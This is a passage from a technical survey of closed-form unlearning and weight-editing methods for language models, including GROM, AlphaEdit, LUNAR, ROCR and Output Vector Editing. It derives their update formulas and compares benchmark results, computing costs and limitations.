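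AlphaEdit's result on TOFU-5% suggests why the editors did worse. AlphaEdit almost completely changed the model's free-form answers, scoring 0.94 out of 1 for forgetting. But when given roughly the first 8% of a true answer, the edited model could typically complete the rest. An editor places one key at the subject's name, which may change how an answer begins without affecting its later words. GROM instead collects a key at every token of the answer.

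These scores measure how strongly the true answers are suppressed, not whether the information has been deleted. The reference model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, scores only 0.71 on TOFU-5% because parts of some answers can be guessed. GROM scores higher because it makes the true answers less probable than they are under the reference model.

The utility score also obscures a loss. It was 0.62 on TOFU-5% both before and after the edit, but the match between the model's answers and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.83 for the remaining invented authors and from 0.93 to 0.72 for real authors. The score held steady because it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its lowest components, and several of those rose slightly.

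Batorski and colleagues then ran GROM on the ZsRE questions, using Lin and colleagues' test code. Each run removed 50 facts and protected 1,000 others. The table shows averages over ten runs with Llama-3.2-3B. The first two columns show how often the model still predicted the original answer, and the third shows how often it was right about neighbouring facts.

| Method | Original wording (%) | Rephrased (%) | Neighbouring facts (%) |
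|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.8 | 32.2 | 28.1 |
| ROME | 32.8 | 32.2 | 28.1 |
| MEMIT | 32.3 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.6 | 29.9 | 27.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| GROM | 3.5 | 4.2 | 28.0 |

The result on Llama-3.1-8B was similar: GROM reduced the original answers from 40.4% to 4.1%, and ZeroUnlearn reduced them to 32.7%.

The gap is very large, but GROM changed only the output head in this test, whereas the other methods edit feed-forward layers. Lowering an answer's logit at the last matrix is a very direct way to stop a model from giving that answer, but it leaves every hidden state for a given text unchanged. This is GROM's clearest win over the fact editors, but the claim that it removes content from the weights is weakest here.

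### Hazardous biology, news and novels

WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The aim is to lower the model's accuracy on these questions without lowering it on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. GROM edited one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the random-direction target and retain keys from Wikipedia text. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 73% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 65% to 55%. Guessing also gives 25% on MMLU, so the model lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy there.

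Fine-tuning did more damage to general knowledge. NPO, which trains the model to treat the answers it should forget as rejected ones, reached 27% on the hazardous questions and 51% on MMLU. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, reached 25% and 44%. GROM and NPO are nearly tied on the combined score, at 0.63 and 0.62. GROM keeps more general knowledge, while NPO removes slightly more hazardous knowledge.

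Stricter protection of harmless knowledge is possible, but it can weaken the unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) pairs hazardous questions with harmless ones from the same field. The closed-form version of its method finds the input directions that carry 95% of the harmless questions' activity and confines the edit to the remaining directions. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6% or higher, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4% to 31.5% in Granite-4.2-3B. These results are not directly comparable with those of the GROM test, which used different models and questions. They do fit the general problem of overlapping keys, since the directions that the harmless questions leave free may carry little of the hazardous knowledge.

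MUSE tests the removal of long texts. In MUSE News, the forget and retain sets contain different BBC articles. In MUSE Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them, so the model should stop reciting the books but still answer questions about their world. The table compares GROM with SimNPO, the strongest fine-tuning method on this benchmark, and with a model retrained without the forget set. All scores except privacy leakage run from 0 to 100.

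| | Recites forget text | Knows forget facts | Privacy leakage | Knows retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News:** unedited | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | −3.8 | 26.4 |
| **Books:** unedited | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3 | 67.0 |
| retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.8 | 48.3 |
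| GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2 | 65.6 |

Privacy leakage measures how well an attacker can tell the forget texts from texts the model never saw, relative to the retrained model, so the ideal value is zero.

On Books, GROM almost stops the model from reciting the novels and preserves nearly all its knowledge of the wiki. The edited model still has more knowledge of the novels than the retrained model does, perhaps because the specificity weight spares any name that the wiki uses as often as the novels do.

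The News result contradicts the claim of strict preservation. Knowledge of the retained articles fell by half, from 54.3 to 26.4, nearly as much as knowledge of the forgotten ones, which fell by 62%. Every other method in the comparison preserved more of the retained knowledge, except plain gradient ascent, which trains the model only to do worse on the forget set and left it with no knowledge of either set. Batorski and colleagues used a retain weight of 10 for News and 80 for Books, which may explain part of the difference between the News and Books results.

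GROM still has the best overall score on both corpora, 55.9 against 49.8 for SimNPO on News and 76.2 against 70.8 on Books. That lead depends on privacy leakage, one of the three forgetting measures in the score. Without it, SimNPO would lead by 58.0 to 53.3 on News and by 74.1 to 73.0 on Books. A company worried about attackers who probe for its training data has good reason to prefer GROM, but SimNPO is the better choice on News if the only concern is the text the model generates.

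The benchmark results also give some support for editing the down-projection. On both MUSE corpora, editing it scored higher than editing any of the other four matrices that Batorski and colleagues tried. On TOFU-5%, though, editing the attention block's output matrix or its value matrix did equally well, so the choice of matrix may matter less when the forget set consists of short answers.

### Where the computing time goes

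A closed-form edit requires up to four computations: running the model to collect keys, solving for $P$, gathering statistics about ordinary text beforehand, and searching for target values.

Collecting keys only requires running the model forwards. This takes less time and memory than training it on the same text, because it doesn't compute gradients or store an optimiser's running averages for each weight.

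The time and memory needed for the solve depend on $n$, the number of inputs to the edited matrix. In GPT-J, $n$ is 16,384, so $A$ has 268 million entries and takes about 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, four times as much as the down-projection itself. Inverting $A$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, here about 4 trillion. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) gives the same growth rates for this family of editors, $n^3$ for time and $n^2$ for memory, and notes that each further edit takes only about $n^2$ operations if the engineer stores the factorised matrix. The solve takes seconds on a current data-centre GPU. GROM's edit of four layers in a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 18 seconds, including the collection of keys.

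The size of $A$ is one reason to edit a narrower matrix. Ronchetti edits the attention block's output matrix and reports that the corresponding statistics for down-projections would take 16 to 25 times as much memory.

Computing statistics about ordinary text can take far longer than the edit. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, point out that MEMIT's second-moment matrix $C_0$ is computed from 44 million tokens of Wikipedia for each edited layer. On one GPU, this took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama-2-7B, though it has to be done only once for each model.

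Most of that work is unnecessary. Without a ridge term, the matrix in MEMIT's formula has an inverse only if the keys include at least $n$ independent ones, so a single edit needs at least $n - 1$ retained keys. When Gupta and colleagues used the minimum, editing got worse. With twice the minimum, about 32,000 tokens for GPT-J, the results were nearly identical to those with 44 million. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for reliable editing, which is still under 0.4% of the original amount. They did not test long sequences of edits or the model's general abilities, where a rough estimate of $C_0$ might cause harm. GROM's ridge term guarantees an inverse with any number of keys, but it cannot protect text that the retain keys do not represent.

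*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation for Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on an A100 GPU, or 25 on the newer H200. Those totals cover all 32 layers, with a separate pass over the text for each one. MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually change only five early layers of this model, and preparing those layers would take a little over two hours on an H200 by the same measurements. AlphaEdit's projection matrix adds about half a minute per layer.

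Some newer editing methods do not use the matrix. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use 1,000 exam questions to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and penalise changes to the sensitive weights. They make this estimate once, before the first edit, and reuse it for all later edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that its method needed 22.1 gigabytes of memory during the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 24.7 for MEMIT.

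Searching for target values is often the slowest part of the edit itself. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, finding the values took 6.5 hours and updating the weights took 0.9 hours. They ran the searches one after another, so running them in parallel would save much of that time. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ZeroUnlearn. Removing 10 facts from Llama-3.2-3B took about two and a half minutes, and removing 1,000 took more than three hours. Nearly all the time went into extracting keys and values and editing layer by layer, while the decomposition that gives the projection never took more than 0.6 seconds.

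This also explains an apparent disagreement about AlphaEdit's speed. Fang and colleagues found AlphaEdit no slower than MEMIT, with both taking 223 seconds per 100 edits on Llama-3. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* measured 41.6 seconds for a batch of four edits, compared with 15.0 seconds for a variant of MEMIT. AlphaEdit's extra matrix work is roughly the same for four edits as for 100, so it probably adds little to the total time for the larger batch, where the search for values takes most of the time.

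Lin and colleagues derived a second closed form for large forget sets, but it is impractical to compute, so they use gradient descent instead. The orthogonality condition links all the rows of the edit, so they must be solved for together. For a model with a width of only 1,000, this would require inverting a million-by-million matrix, which would take up about 4 terabytes.

GROM needs neither a search nor a large sample of Wikipedia, and its timings reflect this. Batorski and colleagues measured all methods on one H100 GPU:

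| Test | GROM (minutes) | SimNPO (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU-5% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| TOFU-10% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| WMDP-Bio | 0.2 | 21.6 |
| MUSE News | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| MUSE Books | 0.3 | 53.8 |

The gap varies mainly because fine-tuning passes over the whole forget set several times, so its running time grows with the length of the text. GROM keeps a fixed number of keys, and its running time depends on the size of the model and the number of layers edited. On a few hundred short answers the two take similar times, and ROME and its successors are faster than GROM, taking 0.6 to 0.7 minutes on TOFU-5%. On a series of novels GROM is about 180 times faster than SimNPO. GROM took 1.8 minutes to edit six layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on TOFU-5%, but 0.3 minutes to edit four layers of a model the same size on MUSE. Two extra layers cannot explain that difference, so the number of keys probably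 differed.

The timings exclude evaluation and the search for good settings. An hour on a single GPU is a minor expense for a company that trains language models, and a faster edit isn't worth using if it loses half the knowledge the model should retain. The speed is more useful for tuning, since an engineer could compute well over a hundred GROM edits in the time one SimNPO run on the novels takes and keep the best, although each would still need testing.

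### Auditing one deletion request

Suppose the forget set combines requests from many people, and one of them wants to know what their data contributed to the edit. That contribution is the difference between the edit and the same edit computed without their example. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity gives this difference from the inverse the engineer already has, which avoids inverting a new $n \times n$ matrix for every request.

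Let $C_i$ hold the keys from example $i$, $D_i$ their targets, and $\lambda = w_f/s$. Leaving out the example changes $A$ to $A - \lambda C_iC_i^T$. According to the identity, the new inverse is

$$A_{-i}^{-1} = A^{-1} + \lambda R_i M_i^{-1} R_i^T, \qquad R_i = A^{-1}C_i, \qquad M_i = I - \lambda C_i^T R_i$$

The only new matrix to invert is $M_i$, which has one row per token of the example. For an answer of 30 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, this means a matrix with 30 rows instead of 8,192. The edit without the example, and the example's contribution, are then

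$$P_{-i} = \lambda\,(DX_f^T - D_iC_i^T)\,A_{-i}^{-1}, \qquad \Delta P_i = P^\star - P_{-i}$$

Batorski and colleagues computed this for all 400 forget examples in TOFU-10%, at one layer. The most influential example accounted for 4.2% of the size of the edit. With 40 examples in the forget set, the largest share was 17.3%. An example's influence depended mostly on how many distinctive tokens its answer contained (rank correlation 0.85), and hardly at all on how well the model had memorised the answer (below 0.1).

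The result is exact for a single layer with fixed targets. However, leaving out an example changes the word counts used to compute the specificity weights, and therefore the targets. GROM also edits several layers in sequence and collects new keys after each, so a change in the first layer would alter the keys for the next.

A more serious limitation is that the audit measures what an example contributed to the edit, not what it contributed to the model during training. Batorski and colleagues present it as a way to account for a user's data, but a person asking for deletion probably cares about the contribution during training. The calculation is suited to narrower tasks, such as reversing one deletion when somebody withdraws a request.

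For simpler models, a formula can remove an example's influence on the training itself. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, consider a regression that somebody fitted by least squares, with coefficients $\theta$. Let $Z_f$ and $y_f$ be the inputs and outcomes to forget, with one example per row, and $Z_r$ the remaining inputs. If all the remaining inputs are available, the coefficients after deletion are

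$$\theta_r = \theta - (Z_r^TZ_r)^{-1} Z_f^T (y_f - Z_f\theta)$$

Retraining without the forgotten data would give exactly these coefficients. With only a sample of the remaining inputs, a rescaled version of the formula estimates them. The derivation works because the original coefficients were the solution of a least-squares problem. It does not apply to a transformer's weights, which come from gradient descent through many nonlinear layers.

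The identity is also useful when requests keep arriving. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a ridge objective much like GROM's to update facts. Its editor inverts the large matrix once at the start, then solves only a small system the size of the new batch for each later edit. The computation per edit therefore doesn't grow with the number of earlier edits.

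## Redirecting a subject to a neutral answer while other inputs stay fixed

GROM makes particular words less likely but doesn't control what the model writes instead, which may be an invented answer. A company that has to remove a person's details would usually prefer a reply such as "I don't know". Models already reply this way to many questions, so an edit can try to make questions about one subject produce the same internal state as those questions do. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) builds an unlearning method on this idea.

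### A vector that leads to refusal

LUNAR needs a reference set of questions that the model declines to answer. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses, or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, to which the model replies that it has no information. They ran the model on the reference set and on the forget set and recorded the output $m$ of one feed-forward layer. The redirection vector is the difference between the averages:

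$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{reference}}(m) - \text{mean}_{\text{forget}}(m)$$

The edited layer should add $r$ to its old output at every token position of a forget question, and return its old output on the retain set. Shen and colleagues compared the replies that redirection produced at different layers, and chose the layer whose replies most resembled apologies for missing information and least resembled refusals on grounds such as danger.

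Only that layer's down-projection $W$ changes. With the forget and retain keys as columns of $X_f$ and $X_r$, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\|W'X_f - (WX_f + r\mathbf{1}^T)\|^2 + \|W'X_r - WX_r\|^2$$

Let $G = X_fX_f^T + X_rX_r^T$, and let $s$ be the sum of the forget keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W'G = WG + r s^T$, and therefore

$$W' = W + r\,s^T G^{-1}$$

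This is a simplified form of the solution given by Shen and colleagues. The edit is rank-one, like ROME's. For an input $x$, it adds $r$ multiplied by $s^TG^{-1}x$ to the layer's output. This multiplier is the prediction of a linear regression fitted to return 1 for forget keys and 0 for retain keys. LUNAR therefore uses a linear detector of the forgotten material to set how far the output moves in a fixed direction towards refusal, and it can be no more precise than that detector.

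### What the formula needs from the data

Like the matrix in MEMIT's formula, $G$ is invertible only if there are enough linearly independent keys, and Llama-2-7B needs 11,008. PISTOL, one of the test sets, has 400 question-answer pairs about invented contracts, so each pair would have to supply about 28 independent keys.

When the keys fall short, Shen and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda\|W'\|^2$, and the solution becomes

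$$W' = (WG + r s^T)(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

This solution always exists, but its objective penalises the size of the whole matrix $W'$ instead of the size of the edit. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every recorded key, then $Gu = 0$ and $s^Tu = 0$, so $W'u = 0$, however small $\lambda$ is. The formula therefore erases the layer's response to $u$, which may matter for other texts. Penalising $W' - W$, as GROM does, would avoid this.

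This problem did not arise in the reported experiments because Shen and colleagues did not use the formula. They trained the down-projection by gradient descent, which they considered more practical than inverting such a large matrix. Plain gradient steps change $W$ only along directions spanned by the recorded keys. Shen and colleagues present the closed form mainly as evidence that the training converges, so LUNAR's results support the redirection target but not the formula.

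### Refusing compared with never having known

Shen and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. Their deviation score is 0 when a model's replies share no words with the true answers on the forget set and fully reproduce the true answers on the retain set. On PISTOL, LUNAR scored 7.8, 6.3 and 5.9 on the three models. The best competing method, which used direct preference optimisation to favour "I don't know", scored between 22.8 and 24.6. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, LUNAR's lead was negligible for Llama (14.9 against 15.2) but clear for the other two models.

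A Llama-2 model retrained without the forget data scored only 34.1 on PISTOL, probably because its invented answers sometimes share words with the true ones. The deviation score therefore rewards refusal more than resemblance to a model that never saw the data.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely edited models resemble retrained ones. They compared the probabilities the edited and retrained models gave to wrong answers relative to right ones, and reported a p-value, which is close to 0 when the two models clearly differ. On PISTOL with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR's p-value was 0.08. On TOFU-5%, it averaged 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B, with large differences between runs, and 0.00 with Llama-3.2-1B. When asked to name a forgotten author, the retrained model gave a wrong name, whereas the LUNAR model replied that the name was not provided. A low p-value is therefore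 not a problem if the engineer wants the model to refuse.

The results on hazardous knowledge are more worrying. Kim and colleagues applied LUNAR to Zephyr-7B using raw documents, then tested the model on separately written multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%. On its biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 55.3%, but accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, also fell from 58.9% to 52.7%. The detector apparently did not generalise well from documents to exam questions.

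The edit can also make a model refuse questions it should still answer. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, applied the same equations to models that read images as well as text, and found that the edited model refused some questions in the retain set. They added a stage of reinforcement learning on retained examples that closely resembled forgotten ones.

### Deriving the null-space constraint

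A null-space constraint forces the detector's response to retained keys to zero. Fang and colleagues begin with the matrix $X_rX_r^T$, whose size depends on the length of a key and not on the number of keys. They decompose it into perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ (eigenvectors) with weights $\lambda_i$ (eigenvalues):

$$X_rX_r^T = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^T, \qquad \lambda_i = \|X_r^Tu_i\|^2$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the squared components of the retained keys along $u_i$. If it is zero, every retained key is perpendicular to $u_i$. Let the columns of $\hat U$ be the directions with zero eigenvalues, and let $\Pi = \hat U\hat U^T$. Then $\Pi X_r = 0$, so for any matrix $P$

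$$(W + P\Pi)X_r = WX_r$$

The layer's outputs for the retained keys therefore do not change. For one forget key $k$ and a desired change $\delta$ in its output, the objective reduces to

$$\min_P \; \|P\Pi k - \delta\|^2 + \|P\Pi\|^2$$

Only the free part of the key, $\Pi k$, can affect the result, so this is ridge regression on that part:

$$P\Pi = \frac{\delta\,(\Pi k)^T}{1 + \|\Pi k\|^2}$$

AlphaEdit also has a term that protects keys from earlier edits, which matters in long sequences.

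The null-space edit gives the forget key $k$ a fraction $\|\Pi k\|^2/(1+\|\Pi k\|^2)$ of the intended change. In the earlier example with $k = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, protecting $q$ leaves $\Pi k = (0.64, -0.48)$, whose squared length is 0.64, so $k$ receives 39% of the change and $q$ receives none. ROME's edit, with nine copies of $q$ in the ordinary text, gave $k$ all of the change and $q$ 9% of it. The strength of the null-space edit depends on the absolute length of $\Pi k$. If $k$ were ten times as long, it would receive 98% of the change.

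Because AlphaEdit treats directions with eigenvalues up to $10^{-2}$ as free, the total squared change in the retained outputs is

$$\|P\Pi X_r\|^2 = \sum_{i\ \text{free}} \lambda_i\,\|Pu_i\|^2 \;\le\; 0.01\,\|P\Pi\|^2$$

The possible damage therefore grows with the size of the edit. It also depends on whether the software sums or averages over the retained keys. With an average over 100,000 keys, the software could treat a direction as free to edit even if one retained key had a component of length 32 along it, which could leave a rare fact unprotected.

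### Making forgetting independent of the question's form

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, used this constraint to redirect a whole concept. They had noticed that unlearning often works only for the kind of question used in training. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about famous people, the probability of the right answer fell by 58% on direct questions but by 6% on multiple-choice ones.

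Their method, ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection), changes whom the model takes a name to refer to. To make it forget Stephen King, they average the key at the last token of his name over five sentences. They also average the residual stream $h_f$ after the same layer, and the corresponding vector $h_t$ for a replacement, such as Donald Trump. The desired change is

$$\delta = h_t - h_f$$

Adding $\delta$ in full at that point would turn one average vector into the other. The null-space formula then gives the edit without a gradient search. Once the projection matrix exists, one redirection takes 21 seconds on an A100 GPU. Direct preference optimisation took up to 40 minutes.

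Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on 200 famous people, using four question formats. The last required the model to spell out its answer one character at a time. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Format | Unedited | Refusal training | NPO | ROCR | Retained, unedited | Retained, ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 46.1 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
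| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 51.1 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 80.8 | 74.5 |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Spelled out | 42.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 43.6 | 42.8 |

ROCR suppresses the answers most in every format and does little damage to retained knowledge. Its effect still depends heavily on the format, with reductions ranging from 71% on direct questions to 24% on multiple choice. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a model with no knowledge of a person can still pick the right letter by chance. With Mistral-7B, the corresponding reductions were 59% and 19%. NPO reduced spelled-out answers in that model by 80%, compared with 22% for ROCR, but it also reduced the retained answers by 72%.

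One problem is that the redirected model can give false answers. When asked for Stephen King's first novel, it named *The Art of the Deal*. Someone who asked a company to remove their details might prefer a refusal to false statements about them. Ye and colleagues also tried a refusal target, which they found by gradient descent. It beat the standard version on some formats, but its effect varied more across formats, which weakened the consistency that motivated the method. Redirecting to random noise worked slightly less well than redirecting to a person, and popular people made better replacements than obscure ones.

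Like ROME's edits, ROCR's may have no effect on a question that leaves out the name, such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?"

### Multiplying for a few facts, adding for many

ZeroUnlearn, which makes a layer's new output for a forgotten fact orthogonal to its old output, has two versions, and they apply the hard constraint to different things. For a few facts, Lin and colleagues multiply the weights, $W' = DW$. Let the columns of $M_f = WX_f$ be the old outputs, and let $\Pi_o$ be the projection that deletes their directions. Requiring $D = \Pi_o D$ makes the orthogonality exact. The retained outputs are protected only by a penalty:

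$$\min_D \; \|DWX_f - M_n\|^2 + \|DWX_r - WX_r\|^2 + \|DW - W\|^2$$

where $M_n$ holds the neutral target outputs. The solution simplifies to

$$D = \Pi_o\,(I + M_nM_f^TS^{-1}), \qquad S = W(X_fX_f^T + X_rX_r^T + I)W^T$$

Because $\Pi_o$ acts on every input, a retained output loses any component it shares with the forgotten outputs, and no choice of target can restore that component. Facts about similar subjects are probably the most affected.

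For many facts, Lin and colleagues instead add an update to the weights, $W' = W + P\Pi$, using the projection from AlphaEdit. They solve this version by gradient descent, with a hard constraint on the retained keys and a penalty for departing from orthogonality.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows CounterFact results in percent. The first two columns give the average probability of the original answer, and the third gives accuracy on neighbouring facts.

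| | Original wording | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 facts, Qwen3-4B:** unedited | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn, formula | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| **1,000 facts, Llama-3.2-3B:** unedited | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient descent | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 |

With 50 facts, the formula removed slightly more than AlphaEdit but reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27%, compared with under 3% for AlphaEdit. Such a loss is expected from a method that protects retained outputs only by a penalty. The loss grows with the size of the forget set. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 1,000 facts could delete up to 1,000 of the 3,072 output directions in each edited layer. Accuracy on neighbouring facts was 20.6% after removing 10 facts and 12.2% after removing 1,000. The formula also became less effective,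 leaving the original answers with a probability of 6.7% after 1,000 removals, compared with 1.0% after 10.

CounterFact is also the dataset on which the formula works best. On ZsRE, the formula lowered the probability of the original answers in Qwen3-4B only from 30.6% to 25.4%, and GROM's tests later showed the same weakness in other models. On the first of three difficulty levels in RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the formula lowered the corresponding score for Llama-3.2-3B from 39.7% to 35.7%.

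The content of the neutral target made little difference. On CounterFact, the original answers kept a probability of 1.0% with the target "I don't know", 0.4% with the end-of-text token and 0.2% with "Hello". Omitting the target made the ZsRE results between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points worse, depending on the model. These scores measure only the old answer, so they do not show how often the edited model replies that it doesn't know.

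### How far the guarantee reaches

The projection protects the recorded keys and their weighted sums. Any other input $x$ receives

$$\delta\,\frac{(\Pi k)^Tx}{1 + \|\Pi k\|^2}$$

which can be large if $x$ overlaps with the free part of the forget key. Both methods in the 1,000-fact test use the projection, yet accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 24% with AlphaEdit and by 40% with ZeroUnlearn. Fang and colleagues found that general language skills held up through 3,000 edits, so the damage may be concentrated on related facts, which a broad sample of Wikipedia covers thinly.

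The equation also covers only the output of one matrix for one key. If it held at every token position in a text, the residual stream after the layer would be the same as before, and so would everything the model computes from it. But Fang and colleagues describe a sample with one key per fact, which leaves out most positions. A text can also mention both a forgotten subject and a retained one. If a prompt mentions Stephen King and then asks where Agatha Christie was born, the edit changes the vector at King's name even if it does nothing at Christie's, and attention in later layers can carry that change into the answer about Christie.

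Overlap between keys also limits how strong the edit can be. Ye and colleagues describe keeping only the directions with zero singular values. That would probably leave nothing to edit, so their results presumably depend on a threshold like AlphaEdit's. A stricter threshold protects the retained keys better, but it also shrinks $\Pi k$ and weakens the edit.

In PISTOL, the companies in the forgotten contract also appear in contracts that the model should remember, and Kim and colleagues found that most methods could not separate the two. A projection would face the same difficulty, because the key at a company's name depends only on the text up to that point and is the same whether the question goes on to ask about the forgotten contract or a retained one. If the edit protects that key for the retained contract, it cannot change anything at that position for the forgotten one. The edit would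 have to act at a later position, after the question has named both companies.

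## Suppressing a memorised passage by rewriting neuron outputs

Language models can recite some passages of their training data word for word. An engineer who wants to stop this knows exactly which words the model should not produce and can choose where in the passage to intervene. Output Vector Editing (OVE), which Hakimi and colleagues published in June 2026 and heavily revised in October, uses that choice. For each passage, it rewrites the output vectors (columns of the down-projection) of a few neurons.

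### Choosing a position and a few neurons

Each memorised passage consists of a prefix, used as the prompt, and a 20-token continuation. The simpler version of OVE edits the model's prediction at one position, called the anchor. The anchor is the first token in the continuation that is not a common function word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. OVE skips these tokens because changing how the model predicts a word like "the" would affect almost any text.

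The multi-anchor version selects the positions across the whole continuation that are predicted to give the most suppression for the least change in the weights. Using several positions also makes the edit harder to bypass. If each suppressed token still has a 30% chance of being generated, random sampling will get past one such token 30% of the time, but past all three only 2.7% of the time if there are three.

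At each anchor, OVE finds a layer that contributes strongly to the prediction, then the neurons in that layer that contribute most. It keeps a neuron only if the anchor token is among the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes most or the 50 it suppresses most. The second group matters because a negative activation reverses the vector's effect, so the neuron promotes those tokens.

### Why not switch the neurons off?

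Setting the chosen neurons' activations to zero, the obvious alternative to rewriting their outputs, can only remove what those neurons contribute. Suppose five neurons each add 0.4 to the logit of the next memorised token, and that logit is 5 above the next-highest logit. Zeroing all five reduces the gap to 3, so the model still recites the passage.

Rewriting a neuron's output vector leaves the neuron switched on and can make its contribution negative, so that it lowers the memorised token's logit. The first version of the paper compared this with zeroing the same neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training corpus. Zeroing up to five neurons changed the continuation enough to count as a success in 31.3% of cases, and rewriting their vectors to suppress the token did so in 60.5%. Rewriting randomly chosen neurons succeeded in only 0.8% of cases.

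Hakimi and colleagues also object that a neuron can serve several purposes, and zeroing removes them all. Their measurements give this argument little support, because in the typical case neither zeroing nor rewriting noticeably changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. On that evidence, the advantage of rewriting is stronger suppression of the passage rather than less damage to the model's other abilities.

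### The update formula

Let $u_w$ be the output head's row for token $w$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. As before, neuron $i$ adds $x_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of the memorised token $t$. OVE asks for a change $\delta$ in the product $u_t \cdot v_i$, and for no change in the corresponding product for any other token:

$$\min_{\Delta v}\; \|W_U^T\,\Delta v - \delta\,\mathbf{1}_t\|^2$$

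where $\mathbf{1}_t$ has a 1 in the entry for $t$ and zeros elsewhere. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W_UW_U^T\,\Delta v = \delta\,u_t$, and therefore

$$\Delta v = \delta\,(W_UW_U^T)^{-1}u_t$$

The inverse matrix steers the edit away from directions that many other tokens share, as $C^{-1}$ does for keys in ROME. But the edit changes the down-projection, so it adds $x_i\,\Delta v$ to the layer's output for any text that activates the neuron. The formula has no retain set, so other texts are protected only if they activate the neuron weakly.

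For a neuron that promotes the token, OVE's target is a contribution with the opposite sign and $\beta$ times the size. The required change is $\delta = -(1+\beta)\,u_t \cdot v_i$, which is 21 times the size of the original product when $\beta = 20$. The engineer can use the same formula to promote a substitute, such as the end-of-text token, the model's second choice or a string of asterisks, by replacing $u_t$ with the substitute's row and making $\delta$ positive.

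### How much of the request is realised

A neuron's output vector in OLMo-7B has 4,096 entries, but the objective has a separate target for each of 50,280 tokens, so the vector cannot meet them all. For example, if two tokens had identical rows in the output head, any change to the vector would affect their logits equally. If the targets were to lower one logit by 1 and leave the other unchanged, the best compromise would be to lower both by 0.5.

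The fraction of the requested change that token $t$ actually receives is

$$c_t = u_t^T\,(W_UW_U^T)^{-1}\,u_t$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. After the edit, the neuron's contribution to the token's logit is its old contribution multiplied by $1 - (1+\beta)\,c_t$. At strength 20 the multiplier is $1 - 21c_t$. A token with $c = 0.2$ gives a multiplier of −3.2, so the neuron now works strongly against it. With $c = 0.03$ the multiplier is 0.37, and the neuron still promotes the token.

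In the earlier example, five neurons contributed 0.4 each to a token with a lead of 5. With $c = 0.2$, the edit lowers the token's logit by 8.4, which overturns the lead. With $c = 0.03$, it lowers the logit by only 1.26, less than the 2 from switching the neurons off. The two approaches lower the logit equally at $c = 1/21$, or about 0.048.

Dividing $\Delta v$ by $c$ would compensate for a low $c$. The target would then receive the full change, as a key does under ROME's hard constraint, but the unwanted changes to other tokens would also grow by a factor of $1/c$, about 33 for $c = 0.03$.

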